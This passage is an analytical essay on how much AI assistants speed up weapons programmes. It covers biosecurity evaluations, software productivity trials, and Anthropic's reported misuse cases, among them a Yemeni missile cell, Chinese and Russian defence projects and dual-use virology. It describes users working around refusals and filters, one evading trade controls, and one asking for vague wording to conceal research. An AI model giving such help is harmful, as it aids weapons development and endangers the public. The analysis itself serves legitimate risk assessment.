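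The estimate fell from 72.5 days for Mythos 5 in June to 15 days in November, even though the November model was more capable. The drop presumably comes from differences in the tasks, the graders or how they made their estimates. An estimate that can change this much for reasons unrelated to the model is a poor measure of what the model contributes.

The table applies each estimate to all 30 months of desk work in the invented 120-month programme. It treats 16 hours as two working days and assumes that the Opus 5.5 teams also had 16 hours.

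| Exercise | Estimated working days without the model | Speed-up on the task | Invented programme if all desk work sped up this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, average estimate | 72.5 | 36 | 90.8 months (factor 1.32) |
| Mythos 5, lowest estimate | 40 | 20 | 91.5 months (factor 1.31) |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 7.5 | 94 months (factor 1.28) |
| Opus 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 97.1 months (factor 1.24) |

The highest speed-up on the task is almost nine times the lowest, but the programme's duration differs by only about six months between the two. The dispute over the graders' estimates therefore hardly matters for this programme. It matters more whether desk work takes up only a quarter of the critical path, and whether better plans would lead to fewer failed trials.

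The Mythos 5.2 results give little reason to expect savings in laboratory time. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, even though a team with relevant expertise wrote the highest-rated one. A team that gets a plan 13 days sooner gains little if it then has to spend those days making the plan workable. Anthropic also concluded that the model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work and misjudges which technical details are important.

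### Outside criticism

An independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objected that the company's decision depended heavily on the subjective views of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had rated the chemical scenarios. With a panel that small, it is hard to tell whether the difference between a 3 and a 0 from individual chemists reflects the model, the scenario or how the chemist used the model.

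The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. Anthropic gave the model two hours and a limited computing allowance for a biological design problem, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. If they are right, a state willing to spend more on computing might get better results than the model did in the test, at least on problems of that kind.

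The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its conclusion on chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design helped to run the crop exercise, but the reviewers wanted a third party to examine all the evidence, including unpublished data, and decide whether Anthropic had drawn the right conclusion from it. Third parties already do this for some of Anthropic's judgements about AI autonomy.

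The Mythos 5.2 exercise had more participants, which partly addresses the worry about small samples, but its results are still hard to interpret. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would trigger it. Without such a threshold, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same modest improvement, and nobody can show that either conclusion is wrong.

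A firm cutoff would make CB-2 decisions easier to check, but it wouldn't show how much the model speeds up a state's work unless the trial used to set it also timed people working without the model.

### A trial that would measure expert uplift

A cheap first step would be to add a comparison group to the existing kind of exercise. Some pairs would plan a harmless project with AI for 16 hours, and others would plan the same project without AI for up to three months. Each pair without AI would hand in its draft after 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 working days. An editor would put every plan into the same format and length so that graders couldn't recognise AI writing. The graders would then score the plans without knowing who wrote them or when.

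The researchers could then measure how long the pairs without AI took to match the quality that the pairs with AI reached in two days. If they took ten days, AI made planning five times faster. If their first drafts were already as good, AI didn't speed up planning. Three pairs working for 60 days would take 360 person-days, which is less than two years of one person's time.

The graders could also estimate how long each plan made without AI had taken, and the researchers could compare these estimates with the actual times. If graders typically guessed 60 days for plans that took 20, that would be a good reason to divide the earlier estimates by three.

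This would still measure only planning. To test whether AI helps teams reach a working result sooner, a larger trial would need a project that includes physical work and can fail. For example, each team could build a portable sensor for a common pollutant in river water. The sensor would pass if it measured a set of sealed samples to within a stated error. It could fail for practical reasons, such as a bad component or an unreliable seal, that no grader would notice in a plan.

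The participants should be teams of four engineers who have built instruments and worked together before. They would order real parts and wait for them to arrive. After a failed test, a team would have to wait a week before trying again, because failures also cause delays in a real programme.

Chance would assign the teams to four conditions:

- Ordinary engineering software and a search engine, without an AI assistant.
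- The same tools plus an open-weight model running on the team's own computers, as a secretive programme might use.
- The same tools plus the newest commercial assistant.
- No assistant, but extra money to hire specialists or build several prototypes at once.

Comparing the newest assistant with the extra money comes closest to the choice a rich state faces. If both groups finish at the same time, the assistant may be cheaper, but the state could have got the same result by spending more. Comparing the assistant with the open-weight model would show how much time a programme loses if it can't use commercial services.

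Teams with an AI assistant would need training, and perhaps a language-model specialist like those in Frontier Design's exercise. If they get a specialist, the other teams should get an extra engineer, so that the researchers don't mistake the benefit of an extra person for the benefit of AI.

The main outcome would be the number of calendar days until a sensor passes. Some teams might never succeed, so the researchers should report the proportion that did as well as how long they took. Leaving out the teams that failed could make a tool look fast only because it led weaker teams to give up. The researchers should also record working hours, failed prototypes and time spent checking the assistant's output, which would show whether AI had shortened each attempt or reduced the number of attempts.

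The number of teams a trial needs depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose completion times for similar teams typically vary by about 40 percent (more exactly, the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.4). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given speed-up, a trial comparing two conditions then needs roughly the following numbers of teams.

| True speed-up factor | Teams needed in each condition |
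|---|---|
| 1.25 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 7.5 | 3 |

If AI sped up expert teams' work on the whole project by a factor of 7.5, a trial with three teams using AI and three working without it would probably be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a factor of 1.25, which is closer to what the invented weapons programme would gain, would take over a hundred teams in total.

A crossover design would reduce that number. Each team would build two different sensors, one with AI and one without, in random order, so the researchers could compare each team with itself. If half the variation in completion times comes from lasting differences between teams, about 28 teams would be enough to detect a factor of 1.25. The two sensors would have to be equally difficult but different enough that a team couldn't reuse what it had learned from the assistant on the first.

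If each sensor took three months, 28 teams of four would spend about 56 person-years on the trial. That is probably too expensive for a university department, but a government or a large AI developer could afford it.

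## What AI does for well-funded organisations in ordinary research and development

Economists and software researchers have measured how AI tools affect the work of established organisations, which are more like a state weapons programme than pairs of volunteers in a two-day planning exercise are. Most have studied programmers, because software projects keep a dated record of every change. They have measured work ranging from tasks of an hour or two to products that people can download.

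### Trials on single tasks

In early randomised trials, programmers finished set exercises 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. The highest figure comes from building a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many of those.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI on real programming work. The researchers, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. They could use search engines either way, so the trial compared AI with roughly what a state's skilled staff already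 have.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which is a speed-up factor of 0.84. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed the reduction was 20 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent cut, and those in machine learning a 38 percent cut.

The slowdown is out of date because it came from models of early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgement is still relevant. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and outsiders who want to know how much AI helps a secretive organisation will often have only its staff's opinions to go on.

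METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had taken part before now needed 18 percent less time with AI, a speed-up factor of 1.22, and that the 47 newcomers needed 4 percent less, a factor of 1.04. The margin of error for each group includes no effect.

The true gain is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that benefit most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown since early 2025.

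METR (2026) also ran a survey, published in May, in which the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgement. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. This is a reason to discount the survey answers, though not a contradiction, because the survey and the trial involved different people and questions.

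### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, merged per engineer each month. Colleagues normally review a pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

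The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of that growth might have happened anyway. In their main estimate, He and colleagues remove changes that affected everybody in the same month, which lowers the gain they attribute to AI to a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 and 18 percent, and both margins of error include zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

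The order to double output had little effect by itself. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI. In the month-by-month estimates, it reached 1.5 times its old level after three months and 2 times after nine, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the gain. Output rose by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. This difference may help explain why METR's programmers, who worked on mature code, gained so little.

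Reviewers could not keep up, because pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company handled most of the excess by having software review it. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

AI-written requests took about 22 percent longer from the first saved change to completion than other requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. If output doubles and each item takes 22 percent longer, about 2.4 times as many items are in progress at any moment. That suits a company with thousands of small independent changes to make, but a weapons programme whose next step depends on one particular result needs that result sooner, and higher monthly output doesn't guarantee that. The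 measurement starts at the first saved change, so it misses any time the developer gained before then, and the whole job may still have been quicker.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but other data are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites figures from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Faros sells tools that track these measures, so its figures deserve some caution. The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited access to commercial tools and many new projects, and they regard its results as an upper bound.

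### From code to released software

A pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured every stage from the line of code to the finished release, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

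| What they counted | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete and AI agents that work alongside the programmer raised coding activity by 140 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The usual summary puts the rise in coding activity at 180 percent, which also includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for those agents because they cannot release software. Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent therefore slightly exaggerates a gap that is already very large.

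Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

The study is observational, and people who adopt AI tools may be about to get busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They warn that their figures leave out software that companies write for internal use and may not apply outside software.

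### AI companies' measures of their own acceleration

An AI company may be the closest civilian match for a well-funded, urgent weapons programme. It hires some of the best people in its field, spends enormous sums and can use its newest models before anyone else.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

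These percentages show who does the work and don't translate directly into time saved. If the 26 percent now took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would be 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people still have to supervise that 26 percent, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

Anthropic's figures for code show a larger gain. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company's code output per person had reached eight times its earlier level by 2026. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review has become the constraint, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The software company with the overloaded reviewers, which had far less money, ran into the same limit.

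Writing code is only part of research. METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went on ideas that failed. Six AI models given the same problem, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. They started from a highly optimised version, so the easy improvements had already been made, as many would have been in an established weapons programme.

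In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. They calculate that this loop can sustain an acceleration in AI progress by itself only if each one-unit rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the current figure is about 9 percent, and they think it is rising.

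The 9 percent figure is uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, warns that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the model call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A weapons programme has no such loop, because progress on a weapon does not improve the assistant. The programme still receives better assistants from outside for as long as it runs. If each unit of capability made its desk staff 9 percent more productive, ten units would multiply their productivity by about 2.4. A measurement taken in the first year of a ten-year programme could therefore badly understate the eventual effect.

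### Why gains shrink between the task and the product

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. How much the chain shrinks a gain depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when extra code is useless without extra people to handle it and infinite when code can replace people entirely. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25.

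A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Call the input from the previous stage *x* and the human effort *h*, set both to 1 at the start, and assume that they matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles *x* and human effort stays the same, the stage produces 1.21 times as much as before. If AI makes *x* unlimited, the stage produces only 1.26 times as much. When that output feeds a second stage of the same kind, the second stage produces 1.10 times as much as before, and a third produces 1.05 times as much. Measured gains shrink more slowly from stage to stage, probably because newer tools also help with the later stages.

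In software, those later stages are mostly review and integration (getting separately made parts to work together). Both would limit a state programme too. Extra reviewers may be harder to find than in a company, because they would need security clearance as well as expertise. Integration might also be harder, because few people in a secret programme know how all the parts fit together. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can clear bottlenecks as long as technical or institutional knowledge does not define the process.

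These studies include almost no physical work, which is their biggest weakness as a guide to weapons programmes. A programmer can often test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails, but laboratory scientists and hardware engineers have to buy materials, build something and wait. The nearest equivalent constraint in AI research is the computing power that companies set aside for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and data, because even a cleverer model needs it to test ideas. Computing power is a standard product that companies can buy in bulk, whereas the hundredth test of an unusual component may need the same rig and the same few technicians as the first.

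A company gains nothing from an app that nobody downloads, but demand would not limit a state weapons programme, because a government that orders a weapon is its own customer and has already decided to use it. The flat download figures therefore don't indicate how AI would affect such a programme. The smaller rise in releases is still relevant, because most of that shrinkage happens before any customer is involved.

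The next table applies several of the measured figures to the desk work in the invented 120-month programme. It counts higher output as time saved, which is generous given how long the AI-written pull requests took.

| Result applied to desk work | Desk share 25 percent | Desk share 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: 19 percent more time | 125.7 months (factor 0.95) | 133.7 months (factor 0.90) |
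| METR's second trial, returning programmers: 18 percent less time | 114.6 months (1.05) | 107.0 months (1.12) |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases: 1.3 times the output | 113.1 months (1.06) | 103.4 months (1.16) |
| He and colleagues, main estimate: 1.46 times | 110.5 months (1.09) | 97.3 months (1.23) |
| He and colleagues, total growth: 2.09 times | 104.4 months (1.15) | 82.4 months (1.46) |
| METR's survey: 3 times as fast | 100 months (1.20) | 72 months (1.67) |

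If desk work makes up a quarter of the critical path, even the speed-up that survey respondents reported for themselves, taken at face value, would shorten the programme by only a sixth. None of the rows in the table accounts for the possibility that AI reduces the number of failed trials.

### How a state might differ from these firms

Cost would hardly be an obstacle. The software company's spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold, to $856 per developer per month. At that rate, 1,000 staff would cost about $10 million a year, a trivial sum for a national weapons programme. Many of the developers on GitHub spread their extra code over more projects, but a state can concentrate its effort. A programme director could move people from desk work to whichever later stage was delaying the programme. Eastwood reports that Demirer gives companies much the same advice.

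A new programme might gain more from AI tools than an old one, because its staff would be writing new software, where the company's gains were largest. A long-established weapons laboratory depends on old code that its specialists know well, and Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown under those conditions.

Secrecy would probably reduce the gains. Most of the software company's improvement came from months of heavy use of the newest commercial models, which a secret programme might have to do without. If the programme kept its teams apart, each team would also have to work out for itself what its tool was good for.

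Hierarchy could help or hinder the use of AI. A government can order everybody to use it, but the software company's experience suggests that an order achieves little until people have practised. He et al. point to older research on the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained their staff and let people lower down make more decisions. Authoritarian weapons programmes have often done the opposite. Targets in such programmes may also encourage false reporting. He et al. checked whether developers had met their targets just by splitting up their work, and found that they had not. Frightened officials like those in Iraq and Libya would have had good reason to report a doubling whether or not it happened.

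The effect of tolerating more risk depends on the task. A government can waive permits and purchasing rules that would hold up a company, and it can tell staff to accept AI output with little review, as the software company increasingly did. Light review may be a sensible way to save time on a routine report or a purchasing plan. But if an unchecked error in a calculation spoils a 12-month trial, the programme loses more time than most reviews would have taken.

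## Observed use of AI in weapons development

Productivity figures from software companies are only an indirect guide to weapons programmes, but some direct observations now exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes six cases in which people in Yemen, China and Russia used Claude for work on conventional weapons. It also describes five cases of biological research with possible military uses, as well as other kinds of misuse such as state hacking.

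Evidence like this used to come from governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators, who pieced it together from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can read what the engineers asked for while the work is still under way. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies" for this reason. But the company sees only the work people bring to its assistant, not the workshop, the budget or the deadlines, and it rarely learns what happened next.

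Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, and it says they are not typical misuse. They come from accounts it caught between December 2025 and August 2026, so they exclude anyone who escaped notice or ran an open-weight model privately. The cases therefore show that such use occurs and what kinds of work it involves, but not how common it is.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to the American broadcaster WDBO, and it published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. A report like this makes the product look powerful and the company look vigilant. But Anthropic also admits that its safeguards let some weapons work through, which is bad publicity. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they have to take Anthropic's word for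 what happened. Its account of what people asked Claude to do deserves more confidence than its judgements about how much Claude helped, because the company had records of the requests but had to guess how much difference Claude's help made.

The users in the weapons and biology cases had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which are more expensive or less widely available. In Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that models a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone or missile software. His comparison does not show how much sooner anyone finished a weapon.

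### The missile cell in Yemen

The case closest to a state weapons programme involves a group of engineers in northern Yemen who were working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a family of missile variants. Anthropic says they used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight.

The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the group in territory held by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that governs much of northern Yemen but is not generally recognised as a state. Anthropic does not name the organisation responsible. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, says the context makes clear that it was the Houthis. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială a fost folosită în Yemen pentru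 proiectarea de rachete ghidate* describes Houthi involvement only as possible.

If the Houthis were behind the cell, it had the backing of a de facto government, though one with less industry and money than most states that have sought advanced weapons. The cell would then fall somewhere between the participants in the novice trials and a well-funded national programme.

The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic compares this to a manager dividing work within a small engineering team. The AI was substituting for experts, so the time it saved depends on how the cell would otherwise have made up for its lack of software engineers.

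Suppose the cell was ready for its first test after 12 months. (This figure and the ones in the table are invented, because Anthropic gives no schedule.)

| What the cell would have done without Claude | First test | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Used another AI model that was nearly as good | Month 12 | 1 |
| Hired software engineers after a six-month search | Month 18 | 1.5 |
| Trained its own hardware staff to write the software | Month 30 | 2.5 |
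| Found nobody and given up | Never | None, because there is no date to compare |

Every row is consistent with what Anthropic reports. The first row would also apply if the rocket took 12 months to build, because the software would have had to wait for the hardware. A rich state would usually be in the first or second row. The Houthis might also have been in one of those rows, since Iran could have lent them missile engineers.

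The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the engineers returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

One failed test is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's help, because new rockets often fail and Anthropic does not say whether the fault lay in the software, the hardware or how the crew ran the test. A cell that fails in month 12 instead of month 18 may still be ahead if it learns from the failure.

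The cell's return to Claude after the test is more informative, because it shows the cell trying to use an assistant to avoid another failed trial. The time a quick diagnosis saves depends on what else the team is waiting for. If diagnosis would normally take a month and building another rocket takes four, an instant diagnosis cuts the gap between tests from five months to four if the team must finish it before building. It saves nothing if the team can do both at once. Anthropic reports no second test, so nobody outside the cell can say whether the advice was good.

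By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had also built its own simulation tools, which worked offline and did not depend on Claude or on commercial engineering software. Anthropic does not say whether Claude helped to write them. If it did, the cell kept some of the benefit after the ban, and comparing its work before and after it lost access would understate Claude's contribution. If the engineers wrote the tools themselves, they were better programmers than the phrase "in place of human software engineers" suggests, and Claude was probably saving them less time.

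Claude also refused many of the cell's requests, so the case shows what a team can do despite frequent refusals. A government with its own unrestricted model would lose no time to refusals, though its model might be weaker. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a companion study published the same day, found that the Chinese open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones on simulated weapons tasks but could still do some of the work.

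The companion study says that real actors have been "successfully using models for this kind of work". That is fair if success means getting usable software from Claude, but the only flight test in the report apparently failed. Some press coverage made much stronger claims. RMF24's *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI. Sztuczna inteligencja pomogła im stworzyć rakiety*, a Polish article from October, repeats a Daily Mail claim that the Houthis learned to build long-range missiles thanks to Claude, but says it is unclear whether Claude played any part in a recent attack on Riyadh's airport. The Houthis had already fired a missile at that airport in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI is not needed to explain their ability to reach it.

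### The Chinese and Russian cases

Anthropic groups the Yemeni cell with three other cases in which people used Claude to develop weapons or related software. It found that the users in all four cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and that they wanted help building and refining software. In the remaining two cases, people used Claude for purchasing and for gathering intelligence.

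| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | What Claude worked on | Furthest point reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, missiles | A weapons engineering cell | Guidance software | A test flight that apparently failed |
| China, defence against torpedoes | Somebody associated with a defence manufacturer | A specification, a proposal and some software | Draft documents and pieces of software |
| China, air-defence suppression | A defence researcher with links to military institutions | Planning and targeting software | Twelfth version of the software |
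| Russia, drone swarm | A small freelance team | The swarm's software | Simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Russia, purchasing | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Supplier searches, tenders and letters | Orders, including one described as shipped |
| China, intelligence on microwave weapons | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three | Research and briefings | A 23-page report for leaders |

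Only the Yemeni case reached a reported weapons test. Much of the other work was desk work of the kind any large engineering organisation does, though for a military purpose.

The torpedo case mostly involved paperwork. Claude helped the user write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, apparently intended for the Chinese navy. The user had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next one. Anthropic says this sped up the normal cycle of human review and shortened the timetable for compliance documents and software. Anthropic gives no figure for either and does not explain how it knows the original timetable.

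The manufacturer, and later the navy, would still have had to read and approve the proposal. A draft that has already been through several rounds of criticism might be approved on the first attempt instead of the second, which could save more time than writing it quickly. But reviewers may also miss a weak design if the document is polished, and the weakness would then show up during testing, when it costs far more to fix.

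The user in the air-defence case produced a suite of about 16 modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radars and suppress its air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic links this person to Chinese state research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. This link makes the case the best evidence in the report that staff in a major power's military research system use general-purpose AI tools. The number of modules and the 12 versions measure activity, as the software firms' pull requests do, so they do not show that the work was fast. Anthropic does not say whether any military unit adopted the software.

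The same user also ran a different model on an internal network and connected the software to it. This is direct evidence about the baseline for a state researcher in 2026, who may already have a private model to fall back on. When Anthropic banned the account, the user lost only whatever advantage Claude had over that model.

The Russian drone case is the only one of the six with even a rough timeline. The team started in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic's reporting period ended in August, so the team took at most three and a half months to get a swarm running in simulation and some of its code running on real hardware. Anthropic says the team designed the drones to be able to choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval.

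The three-and-a-half-month timeline is not enough to calculate how much Claude sped up the work, because nobody knows how long the same people would have needed without it or how much they had built before May. Getting a drone to work in simulation is also easier than getting it to work in a war. Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers with ties to a regional university, and it could not verify their claims of funding from the Russian Defence Ministry and other state bodies. The case is better evidence of what a small contractor can attempt than of how fast the Russian state builds weapons.

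An AI assistant may help a sanctioned state most with purchasing. The procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for suppliers in several countries, collect prices and draft tender documents, in part to get round European trade controls. Anthropic says the system completely automated work that would otherwise take a procurement clerk a lot of time, but it could not confirm that all the goods were for the military. Clerks are paid little, so this saves a government very little money. But if a programme has stopped because it cannot find a supplier for one part, finding one two months earlier brings the whole project forward by up to two months. The assistant would then have shortened a wait that earlier calculations counted as time away from the desk, although it could not make the factory deliver faster.

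In the last case, a Chinese intelligence writer used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts. The aim was to copy the technology, find defences against it and compare it with Chinese systems. Knowing what has worked for others can help a programme avoid dead ends, much as the Livermore physicists benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible.

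In a similar analysis for Anthropic's companion study, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set of simulated social media posts, which ran to about 37,000 words. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read that much, nearly 14 times as long. However, no analyst did the task for comparison, and the model was stronger than the one the Chinese writer had.

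The study does not measure uplift directly. It suggests that AI tools would increase the capabilities of states that are short of analysts or engineers, though limited access to materials would still constrain many of them. This fits the six cases well. The users got software, documents and searches from Claude, but the Yemeni cell still had to build and flight-test a rocket.

### Five biological research projects

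The biological cases are harder to interpret because it is not clear that any of them involved a weapon. Three concerned viruses and two toxins. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and says it does not claim they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. Volz reports that the company could not determine whether the research had a legitimate or hostile purpose and shut down the accounts as a precaution.

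The same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Reading a scientist's messages may not reveal which, because the scientist may not know either. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, some of them learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

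What Claude did for these scientists varied a good deal:

- In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for virus research planned at a military institute. Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same line of research.
- In the second, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about another virus, but only with Anthropic's weaker models. The company judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical.
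- In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the plan for the experiments.
- The fourth and fifth were computational studies of toxins within state-supported programmes, with largely medical aims. The filters mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices making known weapons.

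Writing the grant application with Claude in one hour may have saved little time overall, because the funding decision and the laboratory work still follow. If, for illustration, a scientist would have taken a month to write the application and the funding body takes six months to decide, Claude cuts the time to get the money from seven months to six, a speed-up factor of 1.17. Claude's help could matter more if the plan was better than the scientist's own would have been, but Anthropic does not say how good it was or whether the application succeeded.

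In the fifth case, the scientist asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. This helps with concealment, which is valuable to a secret programme even if it saves no time. The request is also consistent with ordinary caution about publishing sensitive research.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says Claude's help in the dual-use cases ranged from organising documents to real research assistance and "acceleration". It does not quantify the acceleration, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently bringing biological threats closer.

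Specialists interpret the cases very differently. Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who saw the report before publication, as calling them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a much stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and also reviewed the report, said the findings gave real-world support to concerns about covert use by bad actors. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* cites Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, who told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic biology.

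Anthropic's evidence does not settle that argument. The scientists hid who they were, which looks suspicious, but any researcher in their countries who wanted to use Claude would have had to hide, because Anthropic does not offer its service there. Their intentions matter less to the question of speed, since Claude would save a virologist about the same time on data analysis whether the work led to a vaccine or a weapon. Even if Andersen is right, the cases show that state-supported scientists find Claude useful, but they provide no evidence about the later stages of turning research into a weapon, where the Soviet programme struggled.

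### Laboratories that build weapons openly

The recognised nuclear powers have less reason to hide their use of AI. In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. The company said the work would include nuclear security and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would review the uses. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Livermore was making Claude available to about 10,000 staff.

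Both announcements came from the companies selling the tools. They described access and hopes for faster research, but neither included a figure for time saved in weapons work. Livermore also does much civilian science, so it is unclear from the count of 10,000 users how many work on weapons or what they ask Claude to do.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, also worked with Anthropic on a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency evidently considers the risk that these models could help others serious enough to guard against, but the filter's existence does not show how much time such help would save.

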